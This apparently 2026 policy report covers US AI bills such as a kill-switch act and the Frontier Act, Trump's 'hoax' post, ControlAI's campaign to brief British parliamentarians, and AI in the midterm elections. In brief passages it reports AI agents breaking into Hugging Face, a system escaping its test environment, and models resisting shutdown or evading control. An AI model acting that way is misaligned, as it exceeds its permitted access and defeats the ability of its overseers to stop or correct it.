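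Moran's bill with Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them, suspend them or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records. They would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and up to $20 million for defying an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

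"AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. He called it stewardship to make sure that people can still control what they build. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, compares the switch to the brakes that let cars go fast. He argues that companies will dare to use agents for more important work if they can stop them. That argument should appeal even to people who think an AI takeover is impossible. However, a company can turn off only the copies of a system that it runs, not those that other people have downloaded. The switch also works best on a system that isn't trying to avoid it, but Lieu worries most about systems that might resist.

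Obernolte's bill with Lori Trahan, the Frontier Act, is longer and relies more on auditors than on emergency powers. Like Hawley's bill, it covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on its capabilities and risks when releasing it, and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
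- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for an annual audit.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

The law would define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons, cyberattacks without human oversight, and a model evading control. An assessor who found such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the suspension of the model's development or use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days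 and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company would have to obey these orders, though it could apparently ignore its assessor's ordinary advice.

Precautions would count as adequate if they made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the more someone expects AI to achieve, the more danger they can accept. An assessor who believed that a model would soon cure several diseases could approve it despite a real chance that it would kill thousands of people. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires officials to consider improvements in algorithms when they review the computing threshold, but allows them only to raise it. This is odd because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing, which is usually a reason to lower the threshold.

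Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that AI is "advancing rapidly" and that the rules have to keep pace without undermining American innovation. His Republican co-sponsors give other reasons in a statement from his office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin of Florida likes that the bill spares startups. Erin Houchin of Indiana makes an argument that requires no forecast. She points to the system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and thinks companies should not be able to keep such incidents private.

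The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Its targets include laws in California, New York and Illinois. One national standard is simpler for a company than several state ones. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to overriding the states and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the earlier draft, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

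Congress could not sensibly pass both House bills as they stand. The Frontier Act would make the Secretary of Commerce the only federal official who could order restrictions on a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act would give much the same power to Homeland Security.

### The case against regulation

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Most of the Republicans at Hawley's hearing expressed a similar view, mainly because of China. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but did not want the country to fall behind. Ashley Moody of Florida was more open to new law and asked witnesses about options for reporting incidents.

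The argument about China depends on rapid progress, probably more than the people who make it realize. A one-year lead is worth protecting because AI now improves a lot in a year. If it barely improved, a country a year behind would have nearly the same technology. The argument is also stronger against a pause than against incident reporting, because a pause could end the US lead and it is hard to see how reporting incidents would.

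At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told foreign governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He was less certain that May, when Ross Douthat asked him in an interview whether the United States should pause if AI became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. His answer was about who would benefit from a pause, and it left open whether the danger is real. By September 2026 he was backing Trump's attack on the people who warn about AI's dangers.

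David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has explained more fully than most opponents of regulation why he thinks the warnings are wrong. In August 2025 he argued on X that "doomers" had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance. His argument was a good one because it could be tested, and some evidence now counts against it. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic falls short of a takeoff, but it comes mostly from the use of AI in research, which is the kind of effect Sacks thought was missing.

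Sacks also has an explanation for why a company would spread fear about its own product. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. Companies do this, so the suspicion is reasonable. But it is relevant to whether to trust Anthropic's proposals, not to whether AI is dangerous.

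### Trump's hoax post

On September 14, 2026, six days after Coxon's warning, Trump wrote on Truth Social that AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad" was a hoax. He grouped it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reported that he called himself the nation's "Hoax Buster" in further posts that day.

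Trump gave no technical reason for thinking that AI can't take over. He instead questioned the motives of AI leaders, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". They may be calling for it because they believe what they are saying. Trump's suspicion also conflicts with Sacks's, because companies that want regulation to protect them from competitors don't expect it to bankrupt them.

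In the same post, Trump called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet. He complained that Google wanted to build a "massive Plant" in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish data center sites, but *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) notes that Trump cited no company statement about permits.

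AI might not have to get much better to outdo oil and the internet if businesses everywhere adopted the AI of 2026. But the greatest economic engine in history would more plausibly be AI that can do a large part of the work people do now, which means years of further progress. On Zvi Mowshowitz's scale, Trump sounds at least "AI pilled" and possibly "AGI pilled".

Someone can consistently expect AI to transform the economy and reject the idea that it will take over. AI could become very capable and still do only what its owners want, and companies have good commercial reasons to build products that obey. But someone who holds this view, unlike someone who thinks AI will stay weak, has to explain how people will control it. The break-in by OpenAI's agents makes this harder to explain because it shows that a system can become more useful without becoming more obedient, a problem Trump's post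 doesn't address.

### The June directive

The Trump administration had already treated some of those "other things bad" as real. Around the start of June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Later that month, the Commerce Department used an export-control law against two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Lieu, the department felt it had to shut the models down because their hacking abilities were so advanced.

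The directive is hard to reconcile with the view that the companies exaggerate what their models can do. The government interrupted an American company's business, during a race with China, because of a capability that already existed. The directive doesn't prove that anyone in the administration privately expects an AI takeover, since officials can fear what hackers or foreign governments would do with a model without believing that the model has plans of its own.

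Lieu thinks the episode shows why Congress should pass the Kill Switch Act. He calls export control a "blunt trade instrument", with no defined risk thresholds and no options between inaction and a shutdown with worldwide effects. A Republican who dislikes regulation could accept this point, since companies can predict officials more easily when they follow a procedure than when they improvise. The Frontier Act would limit officials further, with time limits, a hearing and court review.

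Two weeks after the hoax post, AI executives met Trump and Johnson at the White House and signed a safety commitment that Trump called "morally binding". It made each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and listed controls and audits that the companies should adopt. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, doubted that voluntary commitments, which the companies had made before, would be enough.

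### Congress after the post

It is hard to tell from events in Congress whether Trump's post drove the parties apart. Johnson had shown no sign of planning a broad AI bill before the post. Hawley held his hearing despite the post, and the Republicans who cited China there were repeating a familiar argument. Two days after the post, John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask the Senate to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. His version would let the companies control the switch. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that anything more ambitious would be impossible before the election and probably after it too.

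Other efforts stalled or were blocked. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators had in mid-September, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. By September 29, talks between Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). None of this separates the effect of Trump's post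 from that of the approaching election. Separating them would require asking the same politicians or activists for their views before and after the post.

Hawley's testing bill went to Cruz's committee the day it was introduced, and a year later Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support it. The Frontier Act went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The December 2026 lame-duck session is the last chance for all three bipartisan bills before Democrats decide which ones come back for a vote.

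## The campaign to brief British parliamentarians

Attention to AI risk had been building in Britain since late 2024, when ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, began asking politicians for meetings. In Congress, attention jumped after a researcher's public warning in September 2026. By May 2026, 125 British politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, more than two months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. ControlAI was very good at collecting signatures, but it had not got a law passed by December.

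### How the briefings worked

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so it approached every member without an introduction. About three of its 9 to 15 employees did this work, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a volunteer group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose these ties, but most of their figures come from ControlAI.

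A briefing was a one-on-one conversation, in person or online, about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. ControlAI's adviser also asked the politician to publicly support a short statement, with their name and photograph on the campaign's website. Politicians willing to do more could introduce a bill that ControlAI had drafted with parliamentary lawyers.

In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes that staff often met lawmakers who had never heard of the risk from AI and left with their support. Miotti thinks this lack of awareness is the first obstacle, and that governments won't accept the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence until they take it at least as seriously as nuclear war.

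A volunteer's *Cheat sheet* for meetings with American lawmakers lists ControlAI's lessons among its resources and gives some idea of the campaign's style. It recommends testing new arguments on staffers, who are candid about what works, and saying yes to coffee. Most of the statistics it suggests are about who is worried, such as the nearly 700 scientists and public figures who signed a statement on extinction. A busy politician can take in a list of worried experts much faster than a graph of AI progress, but has to trust the experts' judgment.

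By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings in the UK, including one with the Prime Minister's office. Of the politicians briefed who were not already supporters, about 48.5% signed. If each meeting was with a different politician who had not yet signed, roughly 80 signed after a briefing, and the other 45 or so signatories did so without one. British supporters also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to them. Miotti's total of 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026 includes lawmakers in other countries.

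### Who signed

Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page names 120 supporters: 44 MPs, 44 peers, and 32 from the devolved legislatures. The MPs' parties differ greatly in how many of their members signed:

| Party | MPs on ControlAI's list | Seats won in 2024 |
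|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party | 1 | 2 |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 |

ControlAI correctly describes this support as cross-party, but it comes from about 7% of MPs. The supporters include every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 and very few MPs from the three largest parties. There are more Conservatives among the supporting peers, who include Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister. Several other supporters are former ministers, who can speak more freely than serving ones but have less power.

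Serving ministers mostly heard from the industry. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI was targeting backbenchers, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the gap still matters because ministers decide which bills the government supports.

### What they signed

The statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialized AI for helping science, growth and public services, but warns that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", a commitment from Labour's 2024 manifesto.

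These sentences commit a signer to little. The first is true even if the scientists are wrong, so a signer need not believe that AI could kill everyone, although lgonza describes the statement as recognizing that risk. The warning about superintelligence covers what it would do if it existed and leaves open whether or when anyone can build it, so someone who expects it in 2100 or rejects the rapid-progress assumption could still sign.

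Supporters have their own reasons for urgency. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that "we have no idea when these systems could come into play" (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). She also complained that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models, and wants heavy investment in British ones. That complaint would be just as valid if superintelligence were impossible. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) likewise reported that supporters feared a future shaped by Silicon Valley.

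Peers also had an argument for acting early that requires no forecast. In a January 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, one speaker repeated Baroness Harding's comparison with the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos long before scientists could keep them alive that long. Rules may well be easier to agree on before anyone has a product to protect. But Warnock's limit was also easy to apply because it only required counting days, and there is no comparable way to tell how close an AI system is to superintelligence.

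### How much the signatures show

About half of the people ControlAI briefed signed, but that doesn't show that half of Parliament would. Politicians who agree to a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation, and most members of both Houses never had a briefing. Miotti reports that many of those briefed had never heard of the risk, so they can't have been convinced beforehand, but they could still have been unusually receptive.

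Some politicians were already worried. In a Lords debate on January 8, 2026, one peer asked the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion a treaty against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer traced this concern to a book read many years earlier. ControlAI could measure how much its briefings persuade politicians by delaying the briefings for a random half of those who accept, then asking both halves to sign before the second half is briefed.

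Signing is also easy, especially for a Labour MP asking their own government to keep a party promise. lgonza replies that the request was demanding because the subject was so new. When the campaign began, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. This is a good reply for the first few signatures but a weaker one for the hundredth, because by then many other politicians had signed.

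Supporters' later actions are better evidence. In March 2026, 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled by the Labour MP Alex Sobel with ControlAI's help. It would let the government shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. According to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026), peers called for a similar "kill switch" in September.

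That month, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence and seek a treaty, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. This request goes much further than the statement. If all of them were among the 93 earlier signers at Westminster, about three-quarters of that group also backed the new request. At least one, Floella Benjamin, probably wasn't, since her name is missing from ControlAI's list, and the American researcher's warning three days earlier may have encouraged others. Still, many of the original signatures seem to have been more than a courtesy.

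ControlAI also signed up parliamentarians about twice as fast as Zero Hour, a climate group that signed up 246 in five and a half years. But signatures are only a means to legislation, and Friends of the Earth did far better at that. Eighteen months after it launched its Big Ask campaign in 2005, the government announced a climate change bill, which became law in 2008. After slightly more than eighteen months, ControlAI had a backbencher's bill that the government opposed. Friends of the Earth had many more staff, however, and the public already accepted that climate change was a problem.

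### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026, under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind it, defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralize or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. A person who built such an AI could face life in prison, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was larger.

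Like the Sanders–Casar bill, the draft also covers abilities that might lead to superintelligence: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human control. Work designed to materially improve any of these abilities would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and letting AI carry out much of AI research on its own would be a crime in itself. These provisions would affect existing systems. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has already found that two OpenAI tools can beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

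The draft would cover a project with a substantial part of its technical or organizational work in Britain, so it could affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, even if the computers were elsewhere. It wouldn't apply to work done wholly abroad, so American labs with no British involvement could carry on. For that reason, the draft would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

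Bills like this very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel made the more modest claim that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". Its second reading, the first full debate, was scheduled for November 13.

### The government's response

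The government took superintelligence more seriously as the year went on, but did not become much more willing to legislate on it. In December 2025 it maintained that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. In a written answer that month, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In February the government told the Lords that it would legislate "where necessary" (Westminster Brief, *AI Superintelligence*, 2026).

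Burnham's new government gave its AI minister a place at Cabinet meetings in the summer, but it refused to support Sobel's bill. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Narayan, by then the AI minister, told an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the energy and data centers to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model.

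This is a poor substitute for a ban. John Buyers of the law firm CMS called it an overstatement in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Developers can train models on material they own or license, and those who use other people's work without permission mainly risk a lawsuit from the owners. Companies can also overcome a shortage of data centers by building more.

On October 19 the government proposed its own AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith's (2026) critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and punish those that refuse. How far the powers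 reach will depend on detailed rules that are still to come. Sobel had tried to amend the same bill in March, so ControlAI may have had some influence, but ministers also had their own reasons to act after a summer of incidents involving AI agents.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill in September, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to examine models or stop dangerous ones. Only one of that committee's 11 members, Chris Bloore, is on ControlAI's list, so the demand for binding rules extended beyond the campaign's supporters.

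Burnham made much stronger claims about progress than ControlAI's statement did. On November 30 he warned that AI was advancing much faster than anyone had expected and could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes this view to his conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI labs. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement on keeping AI under human control.

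Six days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a law on the most advanced AI and compulsory testing before release. He argued that Britain could lose access to the best models, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had not yet passed, and Britain still had no law specifically on superintelligence.

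Reynolds's objection is stronger if progress is rapid, as is the American argument about staying ahead of China. However, the size of the risk is uncertain. Smith cites research finding that 7% of model releases reached Britain later than the US or not at all. The figure for the European Union, which has an AI law, was 11%. The difference is small, though a stricter British law might have a larger effect. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain.

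## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

*The Centre Cannot Hold* (Weir and Cridland, 2026) suggests that the US midterms of November 3, 2026, may have been the first national elections in which AI was a major issue. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters opposed data centers almost everywhere they had the chance. The votes on data centers are strong evidence that Americans don't want them near their homes, but much weaker evidence of what Americans think about AI itself, and weaker still of what they think about its more extreme risks.

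### The local votes on data centers

Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests that day (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that would have endorsed or accommodated data centers, including four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 41 measures were nonbinding.

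The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where about three-quarters of voters rejected limits on large industrial developments, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two exceptions. McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026), which includes earlier votes, counts 46 results against data centers and one in favor by mid-November, with four more votes due in December.

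The 40 out of 41 result could exaggerate opposition to data centers, because a town usually votes on them when somebody wants to build one and the neighbors object. Ohio held 21 of the contests. Polls of people who had no such vote also found opposition. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

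The objections Trapnell lists are mostly about data centers' heavy use of water, electricity and land, their noise, and the strain they put on the local grid. Grove City, Ohio, will now require voters' approval for any development, AI-related or not, that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day, according to Bonatesta.

### Candidates who ran against data centers

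In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centers (Newton, *The AI backlash needs a plan*, 2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". Democrats with tough positions on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

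It is hard to tell how much the issue helped Democrats, because they did well nearly everywhere. Reason notes that Democrats who put data centers at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, which left less of a contrast. Abbott, for example, had grown more skeptical of them before the election. Another possibility is that Democrats used the issue most where they expected to struggle.

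Newsweek tried to measure the effect with its AI Policy Scorecard, which uses votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. The parties' averages were close on everything except data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters.

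That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If about 13 in every 15 House Republicans are boosters, then boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans. The Senate figure is also muddled. Newsweek reports two boosters among five defeated Republicans as 60% rather than 40%, apparently because it also counts Darline Graham of South Carolina, who received more money from pro-AI donors than anyone else. Taking that money is different from having a booster's voting record.

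### The political committees

AI super PACs, a new kind of donor, spent more to support Graham than any other general-election candidate. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

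Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections.

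The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, together more than a quarter of the year's total. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for Leading the Future.

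After that, both networks became cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future raised nothing in the last quarter it reported before the election, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

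Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Fortune found that most Republicans in close races with backing from either network lost, so party probably mattered more than AI policy. The networks' ads also largely avoided the subject of AI (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*), so people who voted for a candidate after seeing one generally weren't expressing an opinion on AI.

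Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, did make AI the subject of their ads, and both want more regulation. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together won all six races it spent in. But it is a Democratic group, and six wins are not very surprising in a year when Democrats gained seven Senate seats.

### How 56% and 1% can both be right

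After the election, two polls seemed to contradict each other. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI drove the votes of only 1%. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Cygnal's chief executive, Brent Buchanan, called AI "literally the bottom option".

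The exit poll had voters rate how much an issue mattered, and they could rate any number of issues highly. Cygnal instead had voters pick one option, and its figure is the share who chose AI. An issue that everyone ranked second would get 0% on Cygnal's question.

In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, all call the cost of living crucial and 56 also call data centers a major factor, but only one cares about data centers most. Data centers would then get 56% on the rating question and 1% on the pick-one question, even though every voter answered consistently.

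Other pick-one questions gave similarly low results. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two from October, and Reason cites a third.

| Poll | What voters answered | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much it mattered to their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% |
| New York Times/Siena | The "most important" issue in deciding their vote | Under 0.5% |
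| Reuters/Ipsos | "The most important problem facing the US today" | 3% |
| NBC News, before the election | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |

Sources also differ on what the rating question was about. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe its subject as "AI and data centers", but Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describe it as "AI data centers". The CBS News article also reports that more than half of voters called them a major factor. If the question was only about data centers, a voter who feared rogue AI but didn't mind data centers would have had no reason to give a high rating.

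More voters gave high ratings to government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than to AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that roughly half of voters in an Associated Press poll called the cost of living and corruption "crucial". The 56% for AI includes people who chose only "major".

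Neither kind of question measures how many votes AI changed, because a lifelong Democrat can call data centers crucial and still vote Democratic. But a small group can decide a close race. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, describes politics as assembling groups of voters with intense views, even when each group is a small fraction of the electorate. Brown beat Husted by five points in Ohio. If 1% of voters there cared most about AI and all of them had switched from Husted to Brown, the margin would have moved by two points, too few to explain Brown's win. At 3%, it would have moved by six points, enough to explain it, but many of those voters would surely have backed Brown anyway.

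Polls that ask voters to pick one issue can also count concern about AI under other issues. Reason argues that voters dislike data centers mainly because the centers might raise electricity prices, so some people who named the cost of living may have been thinking partly of AI. Campaigns seemed to take a similar view. Hashim and colleagues report that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. But just before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were performing poorly. AI probably had a small effect on the election, mostly by making voters angrier about prices and corruption.

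### Opinion by party

Ordinary Republicans are much closer to Democrats on data centers than Republican representatives are. Most Republicans told CBS News that they opposed a new data center in their area. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told Newsweek's webinar that the communities that voted to restrict data centers also show little difference between the parties. Still, 93% of Republicans backed their party's House candidates in the national poll of about 79,500 voters in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026).

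Opposing data centers is therefore popular in both parties but wins more votes among Democrats. Weir and Cridland cite a finding by the consultancy Milltown Partners that Democratic voters reward this position four times as much as Republican voters do. That comparison is more useful to a campaign than either the 56% or the 1% figure.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on September 29, 42% of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29% thought Republicans would. The Democrats' 13-point lead matched their lead on the cost of living and was larger than their lead on the economy. But 16% had no opinion, more than twice as many as on any of the other six issues in the poll, so many voters apparently haven't linked AI to a party yet. Democrats had a larger lead on data centers alone, 21 points among battleground voters,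 in a Hart Research poll described in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, has an interest in that result.

Regulation is popular too. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but voters can say this without giving anything up, and "guardrails" could mean anything from parental controls to a ban on superintelligence. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when only 9% were more excited than concerned. None of these figures measures fear of extinction, since someone can be more concerned than excited because of fake videos or a higher electricity bill.

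### Three different worries

Opposition to data centers, worry about jobs and fear of losing control of AI depend on future progress to very different degrees. Opposition to data centers barely depends on it. Some of Buchanan's focus-group participants seemed to want less progress. When he explained that data centers power services such as GPS and Netflix, they answered that those already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more data centers. Someone who expected AI to cure diseases within a few years might have seen a reason to build more.

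Worry about jobs depends more on continued progress, especially among young people. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years in training and going into debt for work that AI would then eliminate. AI that can already do part of a job can threaten people who hold that job now. But someone starting a career has to guess what AI will be able to do over the coming decades, and would have much less to fear if it stopped improving.

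Worries about utility costs and jobs often came together in campaigns. In Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti, who defeated Representative Rob Bresnahan, ran an ad about big companies that had "taken what they wanted" and left a mess behind. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) links the anger there to both worries.

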